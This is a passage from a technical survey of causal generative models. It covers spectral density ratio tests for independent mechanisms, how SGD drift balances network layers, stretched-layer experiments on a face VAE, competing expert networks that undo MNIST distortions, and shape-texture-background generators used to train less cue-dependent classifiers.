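The ratio equals 1 only when $a$ has equal entries or $b$ does. Apart from an overall factor that can move between the stages, this leaves only two of the infinitely many models, the true one and the reversed one. With more coordinates, the test narrows the choice of models much less. For $d = 17$ there are 16 coordinates, so the data leave 15 numbers free after allowing for the overall factor, and one equation can remove only one of them.

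A better contrast would not detect the reversed model either. Since its $b$ has equal entries, the swap has no effect, its extrapolated class contains a single distribution, and any statistic equals its own average. The eye generator also has a rival model of this kind, whose first filter has one point at position 0 and whose second filter draws both eyes at once. Stretching leaves the single point where it is, so the ratio is 1 and the model can never move the eyes apart. In practice, some of the protection against such models therefore has to come from the architecture. For example, a network whose second filter is too small to cover both eyes could not represent this one.

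The test can also reject the true process. Suppose that process has $a = (1, 4)$ and $b = (4, 1)$, with output scales $(4, 4)$. The ratio is $16/8.5^2 \approx 0.22$. Swapping the entries of $B$ changes the scales to $(1, 16)$ and raises the mean power from 16 to 128.5, so Proposition 3 does not apply. A user who insisted on a ratio of 1 might choose $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (4, 4)$ and wrongly predict that the swap changes nothing.

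Such processes are plausible. $B$ might be a microphone that records low notes four times as strongly as high ones, and $A$ an equaliser that an engineer adjusted to correct it. The engineer could replace the microphone without changing the equaliser, so the two mechanisms are autonomous. But the equaliser's settings reveal the microphone's bias, so each mechanism carries information about the other. Extrapolation requires only autonomy, whereas the SDR tests a consequence of the claim that the mechanisms carry no information about each other.

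### Where genericity comes from

In *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (2017), Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues introduced the idea of comparing a model with randomly transformed versions of itself. They illustrate it with a picture in which a red triangle seems to cover part of a yellow square. The yellow shape might instead lie in front, with a notch that happens to fit the triangle. To compare the two explanations, they count the straight lines that contain all the edges. The picture has seven, four for the square and three for the triangle.

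If the triangle is in front, rotating the square behind it typically leaves seven lines. If the notched yellow shape is in front, rotating it typically gives at least nine, because the edges of the notch no longer line up with those of the red shape. Seven lines are therefore normal if the triangle is in front, but a suspicious coincidence if the notched shape is. Here the rotations are the group, and the number of lines is the contrast. Vision researchers had already used a similar rule, the generic viewpoint assumption, under which an observer should distrust an interpretation that requires a precise alignment.

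Besserve and colleagues give some reason to expect real processes to be generic. They show that if the cause is drawn from a distribution that the group leaves unchanged, the generic ratio averages 1. But individual ratios can still be far from 1. In the two-coordinate model, let $a = (1, 4)$, and let $b$ be $(4, 1)$ or $(1, 4)$ with equal probability. The ratios are then 0.22 and 1.78, which average 1.

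In practice the method needs individual ratios to be close to 1, which requires a process with many dimensions. *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems* (Shajarisales, Janzing and colleagues, 2015) proves that the SDR is close to 1 with high probability when a filter has many weights and its list of weights points in a random direction, chosen without regard to the input. The number of weights needed depends on the input. If the input's power varies across frequencies with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the SDR of a random filter with 25 weights typically differs from 1 by about 0.27, which is a large error for a test meant to distinguish 1 from 1.11.

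The ratio has had some success as a warning sign. Besserve and colleagues simulated five clusters of points in 20 dimensions, ran two standard clustering algorithms, and calculated a generic ratio that detects alignment between the clusters' positions and shapes. When an algorithm recovered the right clusters, the ratio was tightly concentrated. When it failed, for instance by cutting one cluster in two, the ratios were spread roughly from 0.98 to 1.1. Some failures therefore had ordinary ratios, as we would expect from the one-way implication of Proposition 3.

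### Telling cause from effect

The SDR began as a tool for finding the direction of causation. Given two recordings, such as electrical signals from two regions of a brain, each may be a filtered version of the other. Shajarisales and colleagues assume that one of them causes the other through a linear filter, with no hidden common cause, and that the filter does not depend on the input. If $S_x$ is the power of the cause at each frequency, $S_y$ that of the effect and $|\hat{h}|^2$ the factor by which the filter multiplies power, their ratio is

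$$\rho_{X \to Y} = \frac{\langle S_y \rangle}{\langle S_x \rangle \langle |\hat{h}|^2 \rangle} = 1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(S_x, |\hat{h}|^2)}{\langle S_x \rangle \langle |\hat{h}|^2 \rangle}.$$

The covariance is computed with frequency as a random variable. A ratio of 1 means that the filter's strong frequencies are unrelated to the input's.

Suppose there are two frequencies, the cause has power $(1, 1)$ and the filter multiplies power by $(1, 4)$. The effect has power $(1, 4)$, and the ratio is $2.5/(1 \times 2.5) = 1$. If we read the same data backwards, the supposed cause has power $(1, 4)$ and the filter multiplies it by $(1, 1/4)$, giving $(1, 1)$. The ratio is now $1/(2.5 \times 0.625) = 0.64$. The backward filter has to be weak exactly where its input is strong to produce a flat spectrum, which would be an odd coincidence if the filter and its input had separate origins.

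Shajarisales and colleagues prove that the product of the forward and backward ratios is always below 1 unless the filter affects all frequencies equally. The two directions therefore cannot both be generic, and the researchers take the one with the larger ratio as causal. This rule fails for the microphone and the equaliser. The forward ratio is 0.22, while the backward ratio is 1 because the corrected sound has a flat spectrum, so applying the rule would wrongly identify the corrected sound as the cause of the raw one.

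The direction of a generative model, from latent variables to image, is normally known and does not need to be inferred. Besserve, Sun and colleagues therefore use it to check the genericity assumption. If the filters of a trained generator are generic and those of a network running in the opposite direction are not, this supports assuming genericity for generators.

### Decoders and encoders

A VAE contains both directions. Besserve, Sun and colleagues trained one on CelebA, in which the encoder's convolutional layers had the same dimensions as the decoder's, in reverse order. They calculated the SDR for every pair of filter and input channel in each layer, adjusting the formula because the decoder inserts zeros between pixels to enlarge its maps. The most common values in the decoder were close to 1, while the encoder's values were spread much more widely in every layer, especially in those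 that process image details.

They take this as evidence for the principle of independence, because a process with independent mechanisms should have an inverse whose parts depend on one another. The difference is interesting, but it is weak support. The result on random filters implies that an untrained decoder could also have values near 1. The peak therefore suggests that training did not tune the decoder's filters strongly to their inputs, but not that the filters correspond to anything in real faces. Comparing with an untrained decoder would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

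The encoder is also not a layer-by-layer inverse of the decoder, because training only makes the two networks work together as a whole. The inequality for forward and backward filters therefore does not directly apply. Even if it did, it would predict encoder ratios below 1 when the decoder's are 1, which is not quite the same as a wide spread of ratios.

Some of the spread may also be due to chance. The more unevenly an input's power is distributed across frequencies, the more an unrelated filter's SDR varies by chance, and natural images, which the encoder's first layer receives directly, have most of their power at low frequencies. Finally, a real layer adds up the contributions of many channels, while the calculation treats each channel separately and ignores correlations between them.

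### The user chooses the group and the contrast

Every result so far depends on two choices, and a user could arguably make almost any model look good or bad by choosing differently. The dependence on the group is probably unavoidable, because a model extrapolates well or badly only with respect to certain changes. For example, if the intervention on the two-coordinate model doubled both entries of $B$ instead of swapping them, all three models in the table would predict the same scales, $(2, 4)$. The argument for extrapolation already required the user to know the altered mechanism or a family that contains it, and choosing the group is a way of stating that knowledge.

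The contrast is harder to defend because it also requires the user to know which property of the pictures stays constant when the eyes move. Knowing that people's eyes can be closer together or further apart does not by itself tell the user this. Total power stays constant for separate eyes on a black background, but on a real face, moving the eyes apart would cover different patches of skin and shadow, and the power would change.

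The choice can also affect results in practice. Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2021), in *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems*, applied the SDR to recordings from two parts of the rat hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Anatomy shows that signals pass from CA3 to CA1, and the standard method found this direction in 69.0% of cases on average. The method suits processes in which no frequency is special, but brain signals have much more power at low frequencies. When the researchers corrected for this by dividing the signals' power at each frequency by its average over all the recordings, accuracy rose to 82.8%. This correction amounts to using a different group and contrast.

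This example can support either side. A plausible default did noticeably worse than an alternative. But the researchers had a reason for the correction that did not depend on the known direction, and they calculated the correction from both regions together without using that direction. Few designers of image generators have comparable cases with known answers to check their choices against.

Different groups can also lead to the same ratio. The group used for the brain signals shifts the spectrum along the frequency axis, while the one used for the eye generator stretches the image. Both average the input's power evenly over the frequencies, so they give the same formula apart from how they treat frequency zero. A user therefore cannot tell from an SDR of 1 whether a model will extrapolate to shifts, to stretches or to neither.

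A contrast can be learned instead of chosen by hand. Besserve and colleagues observe that a GAN already does something similar. If training succeeded perfectly, the discriminator would give generated images the same average score as real ones. This equality has the form of a genericity condition, with the discriminator as the contrast and random shifts of the latent variables as the group. They suggest applying the same idea to hidden layers. However, a discriminator learns from the original environment. If it was trained only on faces with ordinary proportions, it may well reject a correct prediction of faces with wider-set eyes.

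## How training can undo the independence of layers

When many pairs of layers fit the data equally well, the training algorithm determines which pair the model learns. Besserve, Sun and colleagues argue that the usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tends to find a pair whose layers depend on each other, even when the true mechanisms are independent. A generator could then get worse at extrapolation while still fitting the training data perfectly. They proved this for a very small model and looked for signs of it in a VAE that generates faces. The small model is convincing, but there are several reasons to doubt that it explains the face results.

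### Splitting a number into two factors

The small model is the diagonal one from the previous section, reduced to a single coordinate, with the latent input fixed at 1. Its output is the product $ab$ of two positive numbers, $b$ from the first stage and $a$ from the second. The data are noisy observations $c_n$ with mean $c$, so with unlimited data the best fit minimises $(c - ab)^2$. If the true values are $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, then $c = 2$, and infinitely many other pairs $(a, b)$ fit just as well, including $(2, 1)$ and $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$.

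Gradient descent moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. If the steps are infinitely small, the two numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2b(c - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2a(c - ab).$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore change at the rate $4ab(c - ab)$, so $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant. By Proposition 8, training ends at the one fitting pair that has the same $a^2 - b^2$ as the starting point. It can reach the true pair only if it starts with $a^2 - b^2 = -3$. A start at $(0.1, 0.2)$ leads to about $(1.41, 1.42)$, because $a^2 - b^2$ is only $-0.03$. So if the initial weights are small, as they often are, the two factors end up nearly equal even without noise.

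SGD uses a random sample of the data at each step, here a single observation. With learning rate $\lambda$, which sets the size of the steps, the updates are

$$a_{n+1} = a_n + 2\lambda b_n(c_n - a_nb_n), \qquad b_{n+1} = b_n + 2\lambda a_n(c_n - a_nb_n).$$

If we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to $\lambda$ cancel and leave

$$a_{n+1}^2 - b_{n+1}^2 = (a_n^2 - b_n^2)\left(1 - 4\lambda^2(c_n - a_nb_n)^2\right).$$

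For example, let $\lambda = 0.1$ and start at the true pair, $(1, 2)$. An observation of 3 moves the pair to $(1.4, 2.2)$, and an observation of 1 moves it to $(0.6, 1.8)$. The two errors have opposite signs, but in both cases $a^2 - b^2$ goes from −3 to −2.88. Pairs with the same $a^2 - b^2$ lie on a hyperbola, and the gradient is tangent to it, so a straight step along the gradient always leaves the hyperbola on the side nearer to the line $a = b$.

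If the mean squared error is 1, the average factor is 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and $a^2 - b^2$ halves in about 17 steps. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the factor is 0.9996, and halving takes about 1,700 steps. Proposition 9 makes the same point about averages. If $a$ and $b$ start as Gaussian variables centred on a pair that fits, one step of SGD multiplies the expected value of $a^2 - b^2$ by a number between 0 and 1. (This requires a fairly small learning rate, since a large one would make the factor negative.)

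The drift continues as long as there are errors. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that finite steps are enough to cause it, even without random sampling. But in the scalar problem, full-data steps stop once $ab = c$ because the error is then zero. Ziyin, Li and colleagues also note that the noise can vanish if a model fits every training example exactly. A VAE is unlikely to do so because its reconstructions are imperfect and training draws a new random latent vector each time.

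### The order of the updates matters

Besserve, Sun and colleagues also tried an asynchronous version of SGD, which updates $a$ first and then uses the new $a$ to update $b$. A high observation raises $a$ first, which makes the increase in $b$ larger, while a low observation lowers $a$ first, which makes the decrease in $b$ smaller. So $b$ grows on average, and $a$ shrinks to keep the product near $c$. For small learning rates, $a^2 - b^2$ falls by about $4\lambda^2\sigma^2(a^2 + b^2)$ per step, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the observations.

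The paper describes this drift as going towards the $a$ axis, where $b$ would be small, but the algorithm in its appendix gives the opposite direction. Either way, the pair moves away from $a = b$, even though the data and the loss have not changed. The paper suggests that real systems might use such updates to run computations in parallel, so the final pair could depend on the choice of update, a detail most users would never think about.

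### Equal factors make dependent layers

In the full diagonal model, each coordinate is a separate copy of the scalar problem. After enough steps of ordinary SGD, both stages have the entries $\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the true product in coordinate $i$. This is the square-root model that predicted the swap incorrectly in the two-coordinate example.

Proposition 6 shows what this does to the SDR. It assumes that the entries of the two true stages are independent random draws, so the true ratio approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows. In the drifted model, $a_i^2$ and $b_i^2$ both equal $c_i$, and the ratio approaches

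$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]}{\mathbb{E}[c]^2} = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\mathbb{E}[c]^2},$$

which is above 1 unless the product is the same in every coordinate.

Suppose each true entry is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The products 1, 2, 2 and 4 are then equally common, with a mean of 2.25 and a mean square of 6.25, so the ratio is $6.25/2.25^2 \approx 1.23$. Each learned stage now completely determines the other, although the true stages were independent. If we randomly rearrange the first stage's entries, the true model's average power stays at $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$, but the drifted model predicts $2.25^2 \approx 5.06$, which is 19% too low.

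In simulation, the eye generator drifted in the same way. At each frequency, SGD moved the Fourier transforms of its two filters towards equal magnitudes. Each filter then contains some of the layout and some of the eye's shape. In the earlier example of eyes in a row of pixels, fully balanced filters would have an SDR of about 1.85 on a long row, compared with about 1 for the true filters.

All of this assumes that the data determine the products. When they don't, training also affects which products the model learns. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) shows how the step size influences the solution in that case for diagonal networks with any number of layers.

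### Pushing the ratio back towards 1

As a remedy, Besserve, Sun and colleagues alternate ordinary training steps with steps that push the SDR towards 1. The additional steps change only the second filter, by gradient descent on

$$(\rho - 1)^2\langle P_2\rangle^2 = \left\langle P_2\left(\frac{P_1}{\langle P_1\rangle} - 1\right)\right\rangle^2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are again the power of the two filters at each frequency. The inner bracket is positive at frequencies where the first filter is stronger than its average. If the ratio is above 1, a correction step weakens the second filter at those frequencies and strengthens it at the others. The next ordinary step then adjusts both filters to restore the fit.

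In the square-root model with two coordinates, both stages have squared entries $(1, 2)$, and the bracket is $(-1/3, 1/3)$. The correction raises the second stage's first entry and lowers its second entry until the two are equal. That gives the true model from the earlier example, where $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, 2)$.

This success depends on the example. If the true model had been the reverse, with $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (1, 1)$, the products would have been the same and SGD would have drifted to the same square-root model. The correction would again have made the entries of $a$ equal, which would have been wrong. Since the data are the same in both cases, the user's decision to correct the second stage determines the answer.

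They tested the remedy on the two-filter model in 200 simulations with $d = 5$ and different random seeds. Each simulation started from the true filters, scaled to a total energy of 1, plus noise between 0 and 1 on the weights. They used a learning rate of 0.01 for the ordinary steps and measured the angle between the learned and true filters, which doesn't depend on their overall size. The SDR eventually rose far above 1 without the correction but moved towards 1 with it, faster when the correction steps were larger. The filters also came closer to the true ones with the correction.

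But after very many steps, the filters got worse again. Besserve, Sun and colleagues conclude that the correction may help only temporarily and that lasting improvement may need more constraints, such as other generic ratios. We should expect this, because the SDR supplies only one equation, and noise can still move the model in directions that this equation doesn't constrain. The experiment also started from a noisy version of the true filters. Even with so much noise, this was an advantage that a user who doesn't know the true filters wouldn't have.

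### Stretching the layers of a face generator

The face experiments used a β-VAE trained on CelebA. Its four convolutional layers, in order from the latent variables to the image, were called coarse, intermediate, fine and image level. The researchers stretched all the feature maps of one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5 and ran the remaining layers as usual. They compared the result with the ordinary output image stretched by the same factor.

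| Training | Stretched layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 iterations | Intermediate | The eyes moved apart and mostly kept their size |
| 10,000 iterations | Fine | Slight vertical artefacts |
| 50,000 iterations | Fine | Poorer images with stronger periodic patterns |
| 50,000 iterations with SDR steps | Intermediate and fine | Differences from the stretched image confined to smaller areas |

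Ordinary training produced the first result, which is what the eye generator was supposed to achieve. Besserve, Sun and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer avoided the drift because it has many channels that train in parallel. The fine layer has fewer channels, so it might drift earlier. Its periodic patterns resembled those in the toy model in which the work was split incorrectly between the filters.

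They measured the deterioration as the mean squared difference between the two images over all pixels. For the fine layer, this error grew as training continued, but the SDR steps limited the growth. They also separated the differences by scale in 64 sample images. The mismatch was largest at the scale corresponding to the depth of the stretched layer, which suggests that different layers control details of different sizes.

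The error measure doesn't quite match the goal, though. Stretching a finished picture also widens the eyes, so an image whose eyes move apart but keep their shape has a positive error. The best result in the experiment would therefore score worse than a plain stretch, which doesn't need a generator. This matters less for the fine layer, where visible artefacts accounted for some of the difference. But if longer training made the images sharper, the same small misalignment would produce larger pixel differences, and the error could grow even if the layers separated just as well.

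The comparison with SDR steps is better evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the distortions decreased. It supports a link between the SDR and this kind of stretching, but to show that the SDR itself matters, they would also need to compare it with another penalty on the filters, since many penalties might reduce periodic patterns.

The target was a stretched image rather than a photograph of someone with wider-set eyes, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the generator predicts a new environment. In real photographs, wider-set eyes do not come with a wider background, and the nose and hair need not be wider either. Testing extrapolation in this theory's sense would require pictures from a process in which only the distance between the eyes had changed.

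### From two numbers to a real network

A later paper, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023), supports the basic result for SGD. It covers any loss that stays the same when we multiply one group of weights by a positive number and divide another group by it. If each group is a single weight, the difference between the squares of the two weights decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (the number of examples in each step). For the scalar problem with one observation per step, the paper's formula gives the same decay of $4\lambda^2\sigma^2$ per step as the calculation above. With batches of 64, the size that Besserve, Sun and colleagues used for faces, the 1,700 steps would become about 111,000.

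The drift also depends on the form of the noise. When Ziyin, Li and Ueda added ordinary Gaussian noise to full-data gradient descent, the difference between the squares diverged instead of shrinking.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, also studied how well SGD preserves quantities that infinitely small steps would conserve. If the gradients stay bounded, their bound on the average change grows with the square of the learning rate and with the number of steps. When they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 50 steps at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, the difference in squared size between two consecutive layers was approximately conserved. This result is compatible with the previous one, because a drift that is negligible over 50 steps can matter over 50,000.

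Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that SGD balances the gradient noise between layers, which does not always make the weights themselves equal. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, instead balances the size of the weights, and networks trained with both end up somewhere in between. In the scalar problem the two kinds of balance coincide, because the gradient noise has variance $4b^2\sigma^2$ for $a$ and $4a^2\sigma^2$ for $b$. The distinction may not matter much for extrapolation, because neither kind of balance is related to the true mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect either to produce the right pair of layers.

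Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, attribute a smaller role to SGD noise. In their linear networks, SGD learned features in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. When the training labels contained no noise, the two methods also ended with the same distribution for each feature. However, their derivation assumes that the layers start out balanced, so it does not show how unbalanced layers would change.

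Moving from linear to non-linear networks is harder. Many networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between convolutional layers. For a pair of such layers, Marcotte and colleagues prove that training with infinitely small steps conserves exactly one independent quantity per hidden channel, the squared size of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. Each conserved quantity corresponds to a rescaling that leaves the output the same, where we multiply the channel's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

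Such a rescaling cannot change the SDR, because the overall size of each filter cancels in the ratio. The drift in the eye generator instead moved part of the eye's shape from one filter to the other. With a ReLU between the filters, such a move would generally change the image and increase the loss. Besserve, Sun and colleagues' face generator also has non-linear steps between its layers, so it probably lacks most of the toy model's freedom to drift. Some of the effect might survive if the non-linear steps make little difference to typical images. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang report that networks without exact symmetries behaved qualitatively like those with them, which gives this possibility some support.

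The optimisers also differ, since the theory concerns plain SGD and the appendix lists Adam for the face generator. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. In the scalar problem, the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. The division removes these factors, so both numbers move by nearly the same amount at each step and $a - b$ stays nearly constant. If the product $ab$ is also constant, neither number can drift.

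Marcotte and colleagues found the corresponding conservation law for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) suggests that such sign-based descent may describe Adam fairly well. Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantities for the simplified version in larger two-layer linear networks, so some other drift remains possible. But the proof for SGD is no reason to expect that drift to balance the layers.

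Small initial weights could still lead to balanced layers under Adam, because $a - b$ would start small and stay small. But in the scalar problem, this balance is already present when the model first fits the data, so it would not explain why the face images kept getting worse between 10,000 and 50,000 iterations. The SDR measurements from the previous section don't fit the explanation well either, because balanced filters should have ratios above 1 and the most common values in the trained decoder were close to 1.

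## Generators built from separate mechanisms

A designer can build a generator from separate parts and train each one for a single mechanism, instead of searching a finished generator for modules. The difficulty is deciding which part should learn which mechanism. One approach makes the parts compete for the data, and another gives each part its own training objective.

### Competing experts

Parascandolo and colleagues trained networks to undo distortions of handwritten digits by having the networks compete. They split the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of digits, into two halves. They left one half unchanged and distorted each digit in the other half in one of ten ways: shifting it four pixels in one of eight directions, swapping light and dark, or adding noise. The data did not include labels for the distortions, and the unchanged half did not contain the originals of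 the distorted digits.

Ten small networks, called experts, each turn an image into another image. A discriminator scores how closely an image resembles the undistorted digits. Each training step works as follows:

1. Every expert processes every distorted digit in a small batch.
2. The discriminator scores all the outputs.
3. For each digit, the algorithm updates only the expert whose output scored highest, in the direction that raises the score further.
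4. The algorithm also updates the discriminator to give high scores to undistorted digits and low scores to the outputs of all the experts.

If $E_j$ is an expert, $D$ the discriminator and $x'$ a distorted digit, training the experts amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_j D(E_j(x'))\Big].$$

Suppose three experts process a noisy 7 and their outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Only the third expert learns from this digit. It gets slightly better at removing noise, so it is more likely to score highest on the next noisy digit too. But if one expert happens to do best on many distortions early on, the same feedback can leave the others with no data to learn from. To prevent this, the researchers first trained all the experts to return their input unchanged. Without that step, only one run in ten had arguably good results.

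With it, each expert specialised in exactly one distortion in seven of ten runs. In the other three, one expert handled two distortions and another handled none. The researchers then gave the repaired digits to a classifier trained on undistorted ones. This check was necessary because an expert that turned a distorted 7 into a perfect 1 would satisfy the training objective equally well. The classifier's accuracy was about 99% on undistorted digits and 40% on distorted ones, and the experts' repairs raised the 40% to almost 99%. With only 64 undistorted digits for training instead of 30,000, accuracy still reached 96%.

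The user has to choose the number of experts without knowing the number of mechanisms. With 16 experts for the ten distortions, six won no data and the classifier did as well as before. With six experts, accuracy never exceeded 72%, and some experts handled several distortions, such as the shifts to the left, up-left and down-left. It seems safer to start with too many experts. Two experts could still split one mechanism, though, and Parascandolo and colleagues note that a user would need extra information or visual inspection to notice.

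The researchers also tested the experts on Omniglot, a collection of letters from different alphabets. Each expert applied the same operation to these letters as to digits. Three experts applied in succession also restored letters that had been shifted, inverted and covered with noise, although each training image had only one distortion. The researchers knew which distortions they had applied and picked the experts accordingly. They showed sample pictures for both results but reported no accuracy figures.

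The architecture made this transfer likely. With five layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output pixel depends on a patch of 11 × 11 input pixels, about an eighth of a digit image. An expert therefore can't easily learn what whole digits look like, and a rule such as "copy the pixel four places to the left" works on any picture. The fifth premise of the argument for extrapolation is that learned parts still work on unfamiliar inputs. A designer can make this more plausible by limiting what each part can depend on.

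It is less clear that the experts separated because the mechanisms were independent. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that the distortions contain no information about one another, so getting better at one does not help with another. That is reasonable for noise and inversion. But the other eight of the ten distortions are shifts, which are far from independent under the definition based on Kolmogorov complexity, because changing a number or two turns a program for one shift into a program for another.

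The experts may also specialise because they see only small patches. An expert that processes 11 × 11 pixels at a time usually cannot tell which way the whole digit has moved, so it cannot undo two different shifts. Patch size cannot be the full explanation, because experts with larger patches still specialised well. Under either explanation, competition seems to need mechanisms that are hard for one network to learn together, which is a different condition from sharing no information.

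### Making the experts differ

The competition fails when distortions are slight. If a digit has moved by only two pixels, the wrong expert's output also looks like an ordinary digit, and the discriminator cannot reliably pick the right one. In *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023) found that the original method never separated two-pixel shifts, even with many more iterations. When they replaced the discriminator with perfect knowledge of each digit's distortion, a classifier recognised about 97% of the repaired digits at every distance from one to five pixels. So the experts could undo small shifts, and the problem was deciding which expert should learn from which digit.

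Their solution forces the experts' internal values to differ. After the fourth layer, the network takes the experts in a fixed order and removes from each one's values $u_k$ whatever overlaps with those of earlier experts:

$$v_k = u_k - \sum_{i<k} \frac{\langle v_i, u_k\rangle}{\langle v_i, v_i\rangle}\, v_i,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. For example, if the first expert has $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and the second has $u_2 = (1, 1)$, the second continues with $v_2 = (0, 1)$. With this change, the experts did separate two-pixel shifts. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk also moved some of the data from overloaded experts to idle ones. With both changes, the experts specialised about 3.5 times faster on average, although two of the five runs of the original method had not finished when the experiment stopped.

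But the experts are no longer separate, because each one's values depend on those of all the experts before it. If a user removed the first expert, the others would compute something different. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk argue for sharing information in this way because improving how the model handles shifts to the right should also improve how it handles shifts to the left. Sharing makes sense for learning, especially since shifts have so much in common, but it is a disadvantage for extrapolation, where the user needs to change one part while the rest stay the same. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk leave it to future work to test how well the learned mechanisms generalise to new situations.

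### Shape, texture and background

Both kinds of expert undo a distortion, and each training image has only one. A generator has to run its mechanisms forwards and combine several of them in every image. Sauer and Geiger (2021) built such a generator in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, using three learned parts whose roles they chose in advance.

Each part is a network that takes random noise and a class label, such as "ostrich". The shape network produces a mask $m$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The texture network fills an image $f$ with the surface of the object, and the background network produces a scene $b$ without the object. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

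$$x = m \cdot f + (1 - m) \cdot b.$$

If a pixel has a mask value of 0.9, a texture brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 50, its final brightness is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. When the mask, texture and background networks all receive the label "ostrich", the generator produces an ordinary ostrich. With different labels, it can give an ostrich the texture of a strawberry and put it in an underwater scene. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet allow a billion combinations of labels.

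Because the last step is fixed, training cannot move work into it from the earlier parts, as happened between the two filters of the eye generator. But the three networks can still divide the work wrongly. If the mask equals 1 everywhere, the texture network can draw the entire picture, and the result fits just as well. Sauer and Geiger therefore gave each part its own loss, in addition to one for the finished image. In the version for ImageNet, these are:

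| Output | What the loss penalises |
|---|---|
| Finished image | Differences from the image that BigGAN makes from the same noise and label |
| Mask | Values between 0 and 1, and masks that cover too little or too much of the image |
| Texture | Differences from a grid of small patches taken from the object |
| Background | Any prominent object that a segmentation network still detects |

The loss for the finished image compares pixels directly and also compares features that a trained classifier computes from them. For the mask, the first penalty on each pixel is the binary entropy

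$$-m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m),$$

which is 1 at $m = 0.5$, about 0.47 at $m = 0.9$, and zero when $m$ is exactly 0 or 1. The second keeps the mask's average between 0.1 and 0.9, according to the paper's explanation. The formula printed in its appendix would instead pull the average towards exactly 0.1, which is probably a misprint.

The texture loss uses 36 patches of 15 × 15 pixels from the places where the mask values are highest. The program arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges it to the size of the image, which keeps the texture of fur or feathers but removes the animal's outline. The background network is trained to reduce the response of U2-Net, a network that marks the most prominent object in a picture. As training proceeds, the object shrinks and disappears, and the background network fills the gap with plausible scenery.

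To find out whether every loss was necessary, they switched off one at a time. They measured realism with the Inception score, which is high when a classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes:

| Loss switched off | Inception score | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 85.9 | 0.2 |
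| Finished image | 38.4 | 0.3 |

BigGAN scored 202.9. Without the texture loss, the mask covered nearly everything and the texture network reproduced BigGAN's pictures. Without the background loss, the background network reproduced them instead. The two most realistic versions had therefore failed to separate the object from its background, so image quality was a poor basis for choosing between these models. FID was a poor guide to modules in ordinary generators for the same reason.

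### Training classifiers on recombined images

No photographs of strawberry-textured ostriches exist to compare with the generated ones, so Sauer and Geiger tested whether training on the generated images makes a classifier less dependent on irrelevant cues. Each recombined image has three labels, one for each network (shape, texture and background). A classifier that learns to predict the shape label cannot rely on the texture or the background because these are chosen at random.

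The first tests used three altered versions of MNIST. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour. In double-coloured MNIST, the background colour also reveals the digit. In Wildlife MNIST, striped and veined textures take the place of the two colours. All these cues match the digit during training, but in the test images they are random and only the shape is informative. A classifier that guessed would be right 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy on the test images:

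| Training data or method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning-not-to-learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, five environments | not reported | 78.9% | 76.8% |
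| Original and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Ordinary generated images hardly helped, so the improvement came from the new combinations and not just from having more data. Training with the new combinations changed the classifier's accuracy little on images with the usual colours, where it went from 99.5% to 99.7% on coloured MNIST, from 100% to 97.4% on double-coloured MNIST and from 100% to 99.2% on Wildlife MNIST.

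The methods did not all use the same information, though. The classifier trained on recombined images used the shape labels, so the researchers had already specified which cue mattered. Learning-not-to-learn requires them to specify which cue to ignore. Invariant risk minimisation requires neither and searches for cues whose relation to the label is stable across environments.

In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger show how a user could choose the cue from data. They trained one classifier for each of the three factors in double-coloured MNIST, and tested them in environments where the colours matched the digit in 90%, 95% and 100% of images. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.1% for the digit's colour and from 82.5% to 90.2% for the background colour. Only shape had a stable relation to the label. With this method, the user doesn't need to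 know the right cue in advance, but still has to know the three candidates.

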